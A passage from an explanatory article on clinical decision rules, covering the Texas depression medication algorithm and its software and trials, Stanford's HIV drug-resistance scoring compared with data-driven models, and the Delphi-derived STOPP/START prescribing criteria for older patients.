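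The venlafaxine rule in the first section would therefore apply within a stage. Crismon and colleagues mention the blood pressure risk, but their sequence has no separate branch for patients with hypertension. They also suggest bupropion or nefazodone for a patient with sexual side effects from an SSRI. By 2008 the panel had dropped nefazodone from Stage 1 because of concerns about safety and tolerability.

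There was little evidence for choosing drugs by patient features. Suehs and colleagues call it logical to pick a drug that might also treat a patient's second psychiatric disorder, but they knew of no prospective study testing whether this improves results. A trial of TMAP could test the sequence and its support services, but it would provide little evidence about whether doctors chose the right drug for each patient within a stage.

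### The 2004 depression trial

The state first tried out the algorithms in its clinics. Steven Shon of the state mental health department told Psychiatric Times that this stage was meant to show whether they were practical. Rush and colleagues then compared the algorithms with usual care at 19 clinics. Twelve clinics used an algorithm, four for each disorder, and seven continued their usual care. Patients enrolled over 13 months starting in March 1998, and researchers assessed them every three months for at least a year.

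The team assigned treatment by clinic because doctors working in the same building might share the algorithm. It matched clinics by local authority, urban or rural location, and, where possible, ethnic mix, rather than choosing them at random. The depression trial enrolled 547 patients at 14 clinics. Four clinics used the depression algorithm, six used no algorithm, and four used an algorithm for another disorder but gave depressed patients their usual care.

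In 2004, Trivedi, Rush and colleagues reported in *Clinical results for patients with major depressive disorder* that patients in both groups improved, but those in the algorithm clinics improved more. Their symptoms improved more, as rated by both researchers and patients, and so did their mental functioning, though that difference was only just significant (p = 0.046). According to Psychiatric News' *TMAP Shows Promise In Depression Treatment*, the algorithm group improved 4.4 points more on the 30-item scale that researchers used. The team compared this to the usual gap between an antidepressant and a placebo. Most of the benefit appeared in patients with severe or very severe depression, but the trial was too small to establish that.

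Even so, many patients remained ill. *One-year clinical outcomes of depressed public sector outpatients* followed 118 people treated with a medication algorithm and an education programme. At one year, 26.3% had responded to treatment and 11.0% were in remission.

Several features of the trial could have widened the gap between the groups. The raters knew which treatment patients were getting. Every algorithm patient was starting or changing a drug. Doctors in the comparison clinics changed drugs less often, so the researchers also recruited patients there who had high symptom scores and were staying on the same treatment. Algorithm patients were also more depressed at the start, which left them more room to improve. To correct for this, the team matched patients on symptoms and length of illness, which cut the analysed sample from 547 to 350.

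The statistical model left out clinic effects because the study had too few clinics to include them. If one of the four algorithm clinics was simply better at treating depression, the analysis would have attributed its better results to the algorithm and made the overall result look more certain than it was.

A larger problem for judging the drug sequence is that the algorithm clinics received much more than the sequence. Their doctors had training and expert advice. Additional staff called clinical coordinators rated symptoms and side effects at each visit, prompted doctors at decision points, taught patients and families about the illness, and followed up with people who missed appointments. Psychiatric News reported that both groups had coordinators and education, but the design paper by Rush and colleagues lists these only for the algorithm clinics. Rush and colleagues call TMAP "a study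 of a bundle of interventions" and say they cannot tell which parts produced a difference.

Patients might have improved because someone measured their symptoms and called them back, whatever drug they took. Separating this effect from the effect of drug choice would require a group that got the same visits, ratings and education while its doctors chose drugs freely. The researchers also could not compare how well the two groups' prescriptions suited their patients, because many usual-care records did not show how ill patients were or what side effects they had.

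### Turning the sequence into software

The coordinators cost money, and even with their help doctors did not follow the algorithm closely. *A Computerized Clinical Decision Support System* (2004), which describes CompTMAP, reports that visits were nearly three weeks apart instead of the recommended one, and that doses of venlafaxine, bupropion and nefazodone were too low. The developers, at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center, wanted software to do the coordinators' prompting during the visit.

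At each visit the doctor enters whether the patient is taking the medication, how symptoms and functioning have changed, and how troublesome the side effects are. The program combines this with any blood levels and how long the patient has been on the drug and at the current dose. It then applies its rules and displays treatment options, doses and a date for the next visit. It also warns about errors, such as ordering two benzodiazepines (sedatives of the same family). A doctor who disagrees ticks an override box and gives a reason, and the program then makes every option available.

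CompTMAP's knowledge base sat on a central server, so the developers could update the algorithm without changing each clinic's computers (Trivedi, Daly and colleagues, 2009, *Barriers to implementation of a computerized decision support system for depression*).

To check the rules, physicians and pharmacists who knew the algorithm invented patients at different stages and decision points. The team then entered the charts of 80 patients from the TMAP trial and 80 current patients. The 2004 paper describes this as extensive testing for accuracy but gives no count of errors. Seven psychiatrists tried the program with their own patients and rated its ease of use and usefulness above the midpoint of a seven-point scale.

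A larger field test exposed problems that tests with invented patients had missed. Fifteen clinicians at five public clinics used the software in more than 300 visits with 168 patients. Some patients were stable on older drugs that the algorithm left out. Their doctors saw no reason to change a working treatment, but the early program offered no way to enter these patients. It also had no good way to raise a dose in steps or taper a drug, and a doctor who went back to change a prescription lost the notes on later screens. The developers fixed these faults.

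Other difficulties came from short visits and the clinics' computer systems rather than from the rules. Visits averaged 15 minutes, and doctors at some clinics had to use CompTMAP alongside a separate electronic record. Screens loaded six to ten times more slowly at one site's branch clinics than at its main clinic, and elsewhere the program was too slow to use on a shared server. MYCIN's developers had similar problems with typing and unconnected computers three decades earlier.

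### The 2009 trial in primary care

*A Computerized Decision Support System for Depression in Primary Care* (Kurian, Trivedi and colleagues, 2009) compared the software with usual care in private practices in Texas. Only four doctors took part. Two used the software with 32 patients, and two treated 23 patients as usual. The trial ran from March 2005 to June 2006, and each patient's treatment lasted up to 24 weeks. An independent rater who did not know which group each patient was in scored their symptoms on the 17-item Hamilton scale, on which higher scores mean worse depression.

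The statistical model found a larger average fall in Hamilton scores with the software (p < 0.001). The simpler measures showed little difference.

| Measure | Software | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Response (Hamilton score at least halved) | 59% | 61% |
| Remission (Hamilton score of 7 or less) | 44% | 39% |
| Response by patients' own QIDS ratings | 41% | 26% |
| Adequate antidepressant dose | 71% | 68% |
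| Switched antidepressant | 22% | 9% |
| Added a drug | 12.5% | 13% |
| Average number of treatment visits | 5.0 | 3.7 |

Based on the remission figures, doctors would have to treat about 21 patients with the software for one more to reach remission, but that estimate is very uncertain. *Elusive search for effective provider interventions*, a later systematic review, gives a ratio of 1.13 for remission with a 95% confidence interval from 0.59 to 2.15, so the software could have raised or lowered patients' chances of remission.

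Of the treatment patterns the researchers compared, only the number of visits differed significantly. Kurian and colleagues treat the extra visits as a sign that doctors followed the algorithm, since it specifies when patients should be seen again. That is reasonable, but a simple appointment reminder might also have increased visits. The trial provides no clear evidence that the software improved the choice of drug.

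Each group had only two doctors, so differences between the doctors could also explain the results. The software group received extra training and technical support. By design, its patients all began with sertraline, while the usual-care patients began with other SSRIs. By week 18 only 36 of the 55 patients remained in the study. Kurian and colleagues called the trial preliminary and asked for larger randomised ones.

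### Drug company money and the Risperdal lawsuit

Drug companies helped fund TMAP. Rush and colleagues list unrestricted educational grants from 11 of them, including Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary Janssen, alongside money from the US National Institute of Mental Health, the state and charities. Six of the paper's 14 authors declared their own ties to Janssen, such as consulting, research grants or speaking. The money gave companies an interest in the work of people deciding which drugs doctors should try first.

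Allen Jones, a former investigator for the state of Pennsylvania, brought a lawsuit in Texas over Janssen's marketing of the antipsychotic risperidone (Risperdal), and Texas joined the case. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2012) reported that Jones had uncovered drug company payments to state officials in exchange for favourable treatment of antipsychotics in public programmes, and that he was fired for it in 2004.

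The Texas Tribune's *State Settles Largest-Ever Medicaid Fraud Suit* (2012) described the Texas case as a dispute over Janssen's efforts to get Risperdal on an approved list for the state's poorest patients. The plaintiffs alleged that Janssen had used faulty research, given state health officials trips and kickbacks, and promoted the drug for children although regulators had approved it only for adults with schizophrenia. According to the complaint, as quoted by Fox News, the company also misrepresented Risperdal's safety, superiority and cost-effectiveness throughout Texas Medicaid, which pays for poorer patients' care.

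The state had asked for the $579 million that Medicaid had spent on Risperdal, plus up to $500 million in penalties, according to the Associated Press (2012). In January 2012, just over a week into the trial, Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay $158 million, without admitting fault, to settle claims of Medicaid overpayment from 1994 to 2008. Janssen said it was committed to ethical practice and had policies to ensure it promoted its products only for approved uses.

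A judge approved the settlement in March. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that 40% would go to Texas, 31% to the federal government, 17% to Jones and 12% to lawyers. *Fish & Richardson Pockets $26 Million in Texas' J&J Settlement* (Curriden, 2012) listed $63 million for the state and $49 million for the federal government, but gave lawyers more than Jones, with $26 million for lawyers and about $20 million for Jones.

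Because Janssen settled, the court never ruled on whether the company had improperly influenced Texas officials. The settlement therefore does not establish whether industry money changed a TMAP sequence.

TMAP's researchers dealt with industry funding mainly by disclosing it in their papers. Kurian and colleagues went further for the 2009 trial, which had a grant from Pfizer. They stated that Pfizer, which makes the brand-name sertraline favoured in the software group's first step, had no part in designing the study, analysing the data or writing the paper. Disclosure lets readers look for bias but does not rule it out. Grants to researchers are also a less direct form of influence than paying for a particular rule, as a drug maker later did with an opioid alert.

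The 2008 depression manual does not obviously favour Risperdal (risperidone). It includes antipsychotics at Stage 3, as additions to an SSRI, and rates the evidence for risperidone at level B, below two competitors at level A. However, the manual appeared four years after the lawsuit began, and Risperdal was mainly a schizophrenia drug, so the drug's place in the depression sequence is weak evidence about the project as a whole.

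Cost is a more general concern, because the sequence put newer antidepressants ahead of cheaper tricyclics. Crismon and colleagues defended this order on medical grounds in 1999, because tricyclics caused more side effects, more patients stopped taking them, and an overdose could kill. They also cited a study in which patients who started on fluoxetine did as well after six months as those who started on a tricyclic, at similar total cost despite fluoxetine's higher price. The 2008 manual lets doctors prefer the cheaper of two otherwise equal treatments, but only within the same stage. A doctor can therefore use price to choose between two SSRIs, but not to move a tricyclic up from Stage 3.

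## Stanford's HIV resistance rules, which score each drug

The Texas depression algorithm set an order of treatments and usually left the choice of drug to the doctor. The rules in the Stanford HIV Drug Resistance Database (HIVdb) instead score each HIV drug separately against the virus in one patient's blood, and the doctor then puts together a combination.

HIV often makes errors when it copies its genes. Some of these mutations change the viral enzymes that drugs target, so the drugs no longer block them well. If a patient takes the drugs irregularly, virus with such mutations outgrows the rest and the treatment fails.

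Laboratories find the mutations by genotyping, or reading the virus's genes from a blood sample. Each mutation has a short name, such as M184V, which means that the amino acid valine (V) has replaced methionine (M) at position 184 of an enzyme. The National HIV Curriculum's *Evaluation and Management of Virologic Failure*, a lesson for clinicians, recommends HIVdb's free website for interpreting the results. The user enters the mutations and gets a rating for each drug.

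### Adding up the penalties

Experts give every mutation a penalty for every drug. *Collaborative update of a rule-based expert system for HIV-1 genotypic resistance test* (Paredes, Tzou and colleagues, 2017) describes the penalties as multiples of 5. They run from −15, for a mutation that makes the drug more active, to 60, for one that leaves it inactive. Some combinations of mutations carry a further penalty. For each drug, the program adds all the penalties that apply and converts the total to one of five levels of resistance.

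| Total | Level of resistance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Susceptible | No sign that the drug works less well than against normal virus |
| 10 to 14 | Potential low-level | The mutations suggest past exposure to the drug, or matter only alongside others |
| 15 to 29 | Low-level | The drug works less well in the laboratory, or patients respond less well |
| 30 to 59 | Intermediate | The drug is probably weaker but still has a significant effect |
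| 60 or more | High-level | Resistance is close to the highest seen in the laboratory, or patients respond little or not at all |

Kwendra, Mouinga-Ondeme and colleagues (2026) still used the same five score ranges, with version 10.2 of the rules, in *Low Prevalence of HIV-1 Antiretroviral Resistance Among Patients Experiencing Virological Failure*.

The blog post *My Attempt To Reproduce Stanford HIVdb Sequence and Mutation Analysis From Scratch* (Everyday Is School Day, 2025) gives an example of a combination penalty. For the drug tenofovir, the mutation M41L scores 5 and T215Y scores 10. A virus with both gets another 10, for a total of 25. The two single penalties already add up to low-level resistance, and the extra 10 points bring the score within 5 points of the intermediate level.

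The experts score single mutations instead of writing one rule for each pattern of mutations. Stanford University explains that otherwise a virus could have a pattern that no rule covers. Paredes and colleagues counted 4,749 different patterns among 35,377 viruses with resistance to just one class of drugs, so a set of pattern rules could well miss some.

Adding penalties has the same weakness as MYCIN's certainty factors, because mutations do not always act independently. HIVdb keeps the penalties for single mutations and corrects the total with penalties for combinations of mutations.

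### Two mutations and three drugs

Lamivudine, tenofovir and zidovudine belong to the same class and inhibit the same enzyme, reverse transcriptase, but two mutations in that enzyme, M184V and K65R, affect the three drugs very differently. The table gives the resistance levels in version 8.1 of the rules, released in September 2016, with potential low-level resistance counted as susceptible. The number in brackets is the median result of laboratory tests that measured the amount of drug needed to inhibit the mutant virus, divided by the amount needed for normal virus. A number below 1 means the mutant is easier to inhibit.

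| Drug | M184V alone | K65R alone | Both mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamivudine | High-level (over 200) | Intermediate (8.9) | High-level (over 200) |
| Tenofovir | Susceptible (0.5) | High-level (1.8) | Intermediate (1.2) |
| Zidovudine | Susceptible (0.5) | Susceptible (0.5) | Susceptible (0.4) |

M184V counts heavily against lamivudine but in favour of tenofovir. K65R alone puts tenofovir at the high resistance level, which takes at least 60 points. A single mutation can score at most 60, so K65R must score exactly 60. Adding M184V brings the total below 60, so M184V and any combination rule must together subtract at least 5 points. For lamivudine, M184V alone scores 60, and K65R alone scores between 30 and 55.

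The experts rated resistance to tenofovir more severely than the laboratory results alone would suggest. The laboratory's cut-off for a partial loss of effect in patients is 1.4. A virus with both mutations measures only 1.2, yet the rules call its resistance intermediate, and version 7.0 called it high-level. Wensing, Calvez and colleagues (2022), in *2022 Update of the Drug Resistance Mutations in HIV-1*, changed their notes on tenofovir because recent clinical data suggested that this pair of mutations matters less in some combinations of drugs, which points towards a milder rating for those combinations. A rule that scores tenofovir on its own cannot account for this difference.

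A score of high-level resistance does not mean that a doctor must stop the drug. A 2015 handout from Stanford HIVDB notes that the mutation M184V does not rule out lamivudine, even though it causes high-level resistance to the drug. According to the National HIV Curriculum, patients who stay on lamivudine after the mutation appears have about 2.5 to 3 times less virus in their blood than they would otherwise, probably because the mutation makes the virus reproduce less well. Continuing lamivudine also helps to preserve M184V, which makes the virus more sensitive to tenofovir and zidovudine.

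The program also scores only the mutations it receives. Standard genotyping can miss strains that make up less than about 20% of a patient's virus, and resistant strains often shrink below that share once the patient stops the drug. They can return quickly if the patient takes it again. The Curriculum therefore tells doctors to combine the results of all past tests. If a doctor enters only the latest result, the program may rate a drug as active even though the patient's virus has already developed resistance to it.

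### Where the penalties come from

HIVdb began as a collection of virus sequences from patients whose past treatment was known. Its developers added laboratory susceptibility tests in 2001 and patients' responses to new treatment in 2004. The penalties draw on all three kinds of data, and *HIV-1 Drug Resistance Mutations* adds a fourth influence, the consensus of expert groups.

Treatment histories show which mutations are common in people who have taken a drug and rare in people who have not. This is good evidence that the drug favours the mutation, but it does not show how much the mutation weakens the drug. Laboratory tests measure that directly, though Paredes and colleagues warn that the cut-offs used to judge the clinical importance of the results usually come from a retrospective analysis of a single trial. Patients' responses are the most relevant evidence, but patients take several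 drugs at once, so it is hard to attribute a failure to one of them.

Rare mutations may have hardly any data. HIVdb had only one laboratory result for K65N when the experts raised the mutation's rating for tenofovir from low-level to intermediate resistance.

That change came from the 2016 revision, for which Paredes and colleagues recruited a panel of 16 resistance specialists. The panel rated 160 pairings of a mutation pattern with a drug on the five-level scale, leaving blanks where they were unsure. Anyone whose rating was more than one level from the panel's median had to check that it was not a mistake. This was less demanding than the Delphi method, since only those ratings went back for review.

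The panel members agreed closely after the checks, with between 2.3% and 3.8% of ratings in each drug class still more than one level from the median. However, the organisers had given them HIVdb's existing penalties and comments as background, which may have made their answers more alike. The panel's median matched version 7.0 on 140 of the 160 pairings, but this supports the old rules less strongly than it would if the experts had not seen them.

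The organisers changed the rules to match the panel in 18 of the other 20 cases. Before releasing the new version, they rescored every distinct mutation pattern in the database, listed those whose level had changed, and identified the most frequent ones. MYCIN's team had rerun old cases for the same reason, on a much smaller scale.

One of the 18 changes shows why the rules need regular revision. In 2016 the panel raised G118R from potential low-level to low-level resistance against dolutegravir, when HIVdb had few laboratory results for that drug. By 2026 dolutegravir was a standard first treatment in much of the world. The 2016 rating now looks too mild, because Kwendra and colleagues describe G118R as a frequent finding when resistance to dolutegravir develops and report a roughly ninefold loss of susceptibility.

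### New versions and hidden changes

Stanford numbers each version and publishes the changes. According to HIVDB's *Releases*, version 9.6 significantly changed the rules for four drug classes, and a file compares it with version 9.3. Version 9.8 revised the scores for lenacapavir, a newer type of drug, and added dapivirine. Some corrections concern the program rather than the experts' judgement, such as a fix for a fault that misclassified certain resistance mutations when a sample contained a mixture of viruses.

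Stanford's web service always applies the latest version of the rules. This protects users from outdated rules, but a laboratory that checked its procedures against an older version can start getting different results without having changed anything. The *sierra-local* paper, which describes a program that runs the rules on a laboratory's own computer, compared versions 8.5 and 8.7 on 100 sequences. Apart from the addition of a new drug, the scores changed for two sequences. A laboratory can therefore reproduce an old report only if it knows which version produced it.

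### Agreement with rival rules

Other groups have written their own rules from much the same literature. The best known come from ANRS, the French AIDS research agency, and the Rega Institute in Belgium. Both sets of rules classify viruses as susceptible, intermediate or resistant.

In *HIV-1 protease and reverse transcriptase mutation patterns responsible for discordances*, Ravela, Betts and colleagues (2003) applied four rule sets, including these three, to virus from 2,045 people in northern California. All four gave the same result in 66.4% of the 30,675 comparisons, which covered 15 drugs per person. They differed by one level in 29.2%, and in 4.4% at least one rule set rated the virus susceptible while another rated it resistant. The disagreements for lamivudine's class came mostly from a few simple, common mutation patterns, so they reflected different expert judgements about familiar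 mutations more than gaps in the rules.

Clinicians and researchers often consult more than one set of rules. *Emerging Trends in HIV-1 Sub-Subtype A6 in Belgium* (2026) reports that Belgian laboratories routinely use both HIVdb and ANRS. In Cameroon, *HIV-1 cross-resistance to second-generation non-nucleoside reverse transcriptase inhibitors* (2025) used those two and a German set to reach a consensus. Both studies reduced HIVdb's five levels to three, with every score from 15 to 59 in the middle group. This makes the systems comparable, but it groups a virus that barely reaches low-level resistance with one just short of high-level resistance.

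### Testing the rules against patients' viral load

Researchers can judge HIV treatment by viral load, the number of copies of the virus's RNA in a millilitre of blood. To compare the rules with this outcome, they must first combine the ratings for each drug into one score for the whole treatment. They usually give a drug 1 point if the virus is susceptible to it, 0 if resistance is high-level, and a fraction of a point for levels in between, then add up the points.

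Researchers choose the values between 0 and 1, and their choices differ. Suppose a patient takes tenofovir, lamivudine and dolutegravir, and the virus has M184V and K65R but no mutation that affects dolutegravir. Kwendra and colleagues count intermediate resistance, here to tenofovir, as 0.5, which gives 0.5 + 0 + 1 = 1.5 active drugs. The scale in *Comparison of HIV-1 Genotypic Resistance Test Interpretation Systems in Predicting Virological Outcomes* (2010) counts it as 0.25, which gives 1.25.

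That 2010 study compared HIVdb, ANRS and Rega on 3,763 treatment changes. At week 12, each additional point in the treatment's score multiplied the odds of an undetectable viral load, below 50 copies, by 1.6 with HIVdb and by 1.7 with ANRS and Rega. At weeks 24 and 48, each point multiplied the odds by around 2 for all three systems. The researchers found no difference in how well the systems separated successes from failures at any of these times.

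The rules therefore predict patient outcomes, and it makes little difference which of the three systems a clinic uses. This is consistent with the disagreements Ravela and colleagues found, because a difference of one level on one drug only slightly changes the score for a three-drug treatment. All three systems also leave out much of what decides the outcome, such as whether the patient takes the pills.

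The study was observational, however. Many of the doctors had probably seen the resistance results before choosing the drugs, and patients who took drugs with poor scores may have had few others left to try. The study shows that the scores help predict outcomes, but it does not measure how much having them improves doctors' choices.

### EuResist's model against the rules and the experts

EuResist, a European research network, instead fitted models to patient records. *Comparison of Classifier Fusion Methods for Predicting Response to Anti HIV-1 Therapy* describes how the network pooled data from Italy, Germany, Sweden and Luxembourg and developed three models separately before combining them. The models predict whether a whole combination of drugs will succeed, so nobody has to decide how to add up scores for individual drugs. Treatment counted as a success if the viral load was below 500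 copies, or had fallen a hundredfold, after about eight weeks.

*The EuResist expert model for customised HAART optimisation* compares EuResist with HIVdb on 561 treatment changes. The measure was the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen success a better score than a randomly chosen failure, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The result was 0.80 for EuResist and 0.73 for HIVdb (p = 0.002). For 151 treatments that included the newest drugs, the results were 0.70 and 0.63, but that sample was too small to establish a difference.

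The gap does not show that the experts chose poor penalties. EuResist also used information such as treatment history, which significantly improved its predictions, while HIVdb scores only mutations. Its developers had also fitted EuResist to the eight-week outcome on which they tested it, whereas HIVdb's experts aimed to rate resistance to single drugs.

Zazzi, Kaiser and colleagues (2011) then compared the model with people in *Prediction of response to antiretroviral therapy by human experts and by the EuResist data-driven expert system*. They took 25 cases from the database's validation set and gave ten HIV resistance specialists all the current and past data on each patient. The specialists predicted whether each treatment would succeed at eight weeks and estimated the probability. Of the 25 treatments, 15 had succeeded and 10 had failed.

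| Predictor | Wrong predictions, out of 25 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EuResist model | 6 | 76% |
| Ten specialists, average | 9.1 (range 6 to 13) | 64% |
| Predicting success every time | 10 | 60% |

The last row, calculated from the outcomes, shows how someone would have done by predicting success for every patient. The specialists' average was barely better. They also agreed only moderately with one another (a kappa of 0.355, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The MYCIN evaluation had used specialists' opinions as the standard of correctness. If its raters were no better at predicting outcomes than these HIV specialists, a high approval rating would have been weak evidence that patients recovered.

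But 25 cases are too few to show whether the model is better than the specialists. Its 19 correct predictions are compatible with a true accuracy from about 55% to 91%, and the best specialist made no more errors than the model. The cases also came from EuResist's own database, so the model had learned from similar clinics and records. The specialists predicted whether given combinations would work but did not choose treatments, which also requires a doctor to consider side effects, other illnesses and what the patient is willing to take.

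Fitted models have not replaced the rules. Another group, the HIV Resistance Response Database Initiative (RDI), launched a free prediction tool in 2010 and now describes it in the past tense, while researchers were still applying new versions of HIVdb in 2026. One likely reason is that experts can write a penalty for a new drug from early laboratory and trial results, but a model can't be fitted until enough patients have taken the drug. Some work also combines the two methods. *Incorporating temporal dynamics of mutations to enhance the prediction capability* (2024) fitted models to EuResist's records and used mutation information from HIVdb as one input.

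### Why these rules are easier to test than psychiatric ones

HIV researchers can measure the outcome of treatment by machine within weeks. According to the Curriculum, nearly all patients who take their pills and start without resistance should have fewer than 50 copies of the virus by week 24. Most experts promptly order a resistance test if the viral load has not fallen at least tenfold after four to eight weeks. Depression trials rely on questionnaires and interviews, which a rater may score more generously if they know which treatment a patient received, as may have happened in Texas. Many depressed patients also improve without an effective drug, whereas HIV rarely disappears from the blood without one.

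Laboratory tests can also partly show why an HIV drug fails. A laboratory can find M184V in a patient's virus, grow virus with that mutation, add lamivudine and see whether the drug still works. No such test exists for the rule that a patient with insomnia should have a sedating antidepressant. If the patient does not improve, the rule may have been wrong, the dose too low or the depression unresponsive to any drug of that kind. Developers of antidepressant tools that use patient data have the same problem. They can fit a model to symptom scores but cannot test the basis for its recommendations in a laboratory.

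Even with HIV, treatment often fails for reasons other than drug resistance, which is what the rules measure. Kwendra and colleagues followed 603 people on dolutegravir-based treatment in Bunia, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and treatment failed in 74. Of the 51 whose virus they could score fully, 50 had the maximum of 3 points, meaning that HIVdb rated all three of their drugs as active. The researchers blame interrupted treatment in a region where armed conflict displaces people and disrupts drug supplies, and they call for more help with taking the drugs. Switching these 50 patients to other drugs because of their viral load alone would have replaced drugs to which their virus was still susceptible.

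## STOPP/START criteria for older patients, tested in trials

An older patient with several illnesses may take ten drugs, and no single measurement shows whether the combination is right, as viral load does for HIV drugs. Geriatricians have therefore written criteria for checking a patient's whole drug list. The Screening Tool of Older Persons' Prescriptions (STOPP) lists drugs that may do more harm than good in older people, usually in those with a particular condition. The Screening Tool to Alert to Right Treatment (START) lists drugs that older people with a particular condition often need but do not get.

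The first version, in 2008, had 87 criteria and the second, in 2015, had 114. O’Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues (2023), in *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people*, published a third version with 133 STOPP and 57 START criteria. Dalleur, Sibille and colleagues (2025), in *Improving usability of the STOPP/START version 3 criteria*, summarise the changes. Three of the criteria, in paraphrase, are:

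- STOPP D3: avoid an SNRI, such as venlafaxine, in a patient with severe hypertension.
- STOPP D7: avoid an SSRI in a patient with significant bleeding.
- START C1: consider an anticoagulant for a patient with atrial fibrillation.

D3 covers the same risk as the venlafaxine rule in the first section, but applies only when the hypertension is severe. A match means that somebody should review the prescription, but doesn't prove that it is wrong, so researchers call such prescriptions "potentially inappropriate".

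### How a Delphi panel settles the criteria

The third version came from a Delphi process. The panel consisted of 11 senior academic physicians from eight European countries, all specialists in drug treatment for older people. O’Mahony and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Two reviewers checked the second version against research published from 2014 to 2022. The panel removed three criteria as outdated.
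2. The reviewers and panel members proposed 93 new criteria, which left 204 to rate. They dropped any proposal on which they could not reach a preliminary consensus.
3. Each panel member rated every criterion online, from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree).
4. The team accepted a criterion if the median rating was 1 or 2 and the 75th percentile was no higher than 2. It rejected those with a median above 2 and sent borderline ones back for another round.

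| Round | Criteria rated | Accepted | Rejected | Sent to next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 204 | 183 | 3 | 18 |
| 2 | 18 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The accepted criteria add up to 191, one more than the published list contains.

With 11 members, the threshold means that at least nine must agree or strongly agree, so a criterion can pass even if the other two strongly disagree. The threshold doesn't depend directly on the evidence, so a criterion based on several large trials needs the same level of agreement as one based on pharmacological reasoning. The panel accepted 90% of the proposals in the first round, partly because its own members had helped to write and filter the list.

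One of the rejected proposals advised against SNRIs in patients with chronic insomnia, on the grounds that the drugs would probably make it worse. The psychopharmacologists who favoured sedating antidepressants for patients who cannot sleep reasoned similarly. They wrote their rule on the basis of a plausible mechanism, but the experts who considered the SNRI proposal were not persuaded.

Unlike the Texas depression panel, this panel never met to discuss the criteria. O'Mahony and colleagues argue that this kept members from deferring to a senior colleague or to the group. It also meant that a member with a good objection could not try to persuade the others in a meeting.

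### The French consensus on antidepressants

French specialists Houix, Lepetit and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Optimizing antidepressant use in geriatric depression*, which aimed to help general practitioners and other non-specialists treat depression in people over 75, or over 65 with at least three chronic conditions. A small research team drafted 53 items from the literature. A separate panel of 20 to 23 experts then rated them in four rounds between March and October 2024. More than half of the panel were old-age psychiatrists, and the others included pharmacists and geriatricians.

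The experts rated each item from 1 to 9, and a score of 7 or more counted as agreement. An item passed if its median score was at least 7 and at least 80% of the experts (16 of 20) agreed. Anyone who gave a score below 7 had to explain why, and the research team used the comments to rewrite items that had failed. The team dropped an item if fewer than 30% agreed and the comments suggested no useful change. The process produced 57 items and a decision tree.

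Experts can reach agreement because the advice itself was changed between rounds. The first draft listed vortioxetine, a newer antidepressant, as a good alternative in most cases. Many experts had too little experience with it in older patients, so the final version lists it as a second-line option. The experts also disagreed about whether venlafaxine disturbs the heart's rhythm. The final tool does not list it among the drugs to avoid in patients with heart rhythm problems, but duloxetine, another SNRI, is preferred. A program that applied only the final wording would not show how much the experts had disagreed.

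### What agreement can and cannot establish

Agreement among specialists shows that a rule reflects more than one person's habit. It also gives doctors a reason to take the rule seriously where trials are scarce, as they are for older patients with several illnesses. But, as in the MYCIN evaluation, agreement does not measure whether patients benefit.

The French panel's first-line drugs are sertraline, citalopram and escitalopram. Houix and colleagues acknowledge that trials in late-life depression had not shown that citalopram or escitalopram worked better than placebo. They respond that expert opinion "may sometimes precede or complement published evidence", but here the trials came first and their results were unfavourable. The experts' other reasons, including relatively few drug interactions and a good safety record, support choosing citalopram over a riskier antidepressant but do not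 show that it relieves depression in this age group.

Agreement also depends on who is on the panel. Hospital staff made up 91% of the French experts, although the tool is meant for primary care. Items that required an electrocardiogram or a walking test passed with only 80% to 90% agreement, partly because family doctors may not have time for these tests. Other panels may produce very different lists. *Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing Identified Using STOPP/START Version 3 in Geriatric Patients* cites an analysis of 58 sets of explicit prescribing criteria that found little overlap. Some of the variation must come from differences in purpose and in the drugs each country uses, but it is still a reason not to treat one panel's list as the standard of correct prescribing.

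Experts can also disagree with a rule after reviewing a patient's record. Houix and colleagues describe a 2019 study of 347 older psychiatric inpatients, over 70% of whom had at least one potentially inappropriate psychiatric prescription. Reviewers examined a subset of the records and judged 60% of these prescriptions clinically appropriate and about 9% unjustified. Many psychiatric inpatients have already failed to improve on the drugs preferred under a general list.

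### Turning the criteria into code

The wording of the second version often left room for interpretation. Sallevelt, Huibers and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of clarity of the STOPP/START criteria for clinical applicability in prescribing*, had a trainee geriatrician and a trainee hospital pharmacist score how clearly each criterion stated what to do, for which patients and why. On a scale where 100% is perfectly clear, descriptions of the patient averaged 60% for STOPP and 57% for START. A condition that gave an exact cut-off for kidney function scored 100%, while "severe hypertension or severe heart failure" and "persistent major depressive symptoms" each scored 33%. Only 13 of the 80 STOPP criteria scored well on all three parts.

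In *Conversion of STOPP/START version 2 into coded algorithms for software implementation*, Huibers, Sallevelt and colleagues (2019) translated the criteria into standard codes for diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. In effect, this required a second group of experts to decide what the original experts had meant. Through a four-round consensus procedure, they agreed on code for all 34 START criteria and 76 of the 80 STOPP criteria.

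Even well-coded rules need data that many records lack. *Potentially inappropriate prescribing in polymedicated older adults with atrial fibrillation and multimorbidity* based its rules on this work, but Swedish register data could support only 52 of the STOPP criteria and 20 of the START criteria. *Use of an Electronic Clinical Decision Support System in Primary Care* cites an estimate that 67% of STOPP criteria require additional clinical information, compared with 31% of the Beers criteria, an American list of drugs to avoid in older people. STOPP criteria depend on the individual patient's condition, which makes their advice more specific but harder to automate.

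The hardest criterion to automate may be STOPP A1, which in the second version flags any drug prescribed without an evidence-based reason. Suppose a patient takes a drug that reduces stomach acid, and her record gives its name and dose but no diagnosis to explain it. She may have heartburn that nobody recorded, in which case she should probably continue the drug. Or a hospital doctor may have started it to protect her stomach from a painkiller she no longer takes, in which case she could probably stop. A program that compares her drugs with her diagnoses cannot distinguish these cases. *Investigating the impact of a pharmacist intervention on inappropriate prescribing practices* left out A1, along with 14 other STOPP and 11 START criteria, mainly because the data lacked the necessary information.

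The publishers of the third version supplied the criteria in two files, and Dalleur and colleagues found that the files differed on 49 STOPP criteria. They judged that 17 of the differences could affect how people apply the criteria. For example, one criterion sets a limit of 12 months in one file and 6 months in the other. Two programmers could each copy one of the official files correctly and still build software that gives different advice.

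### From agreement between raters to fewer drug reactions

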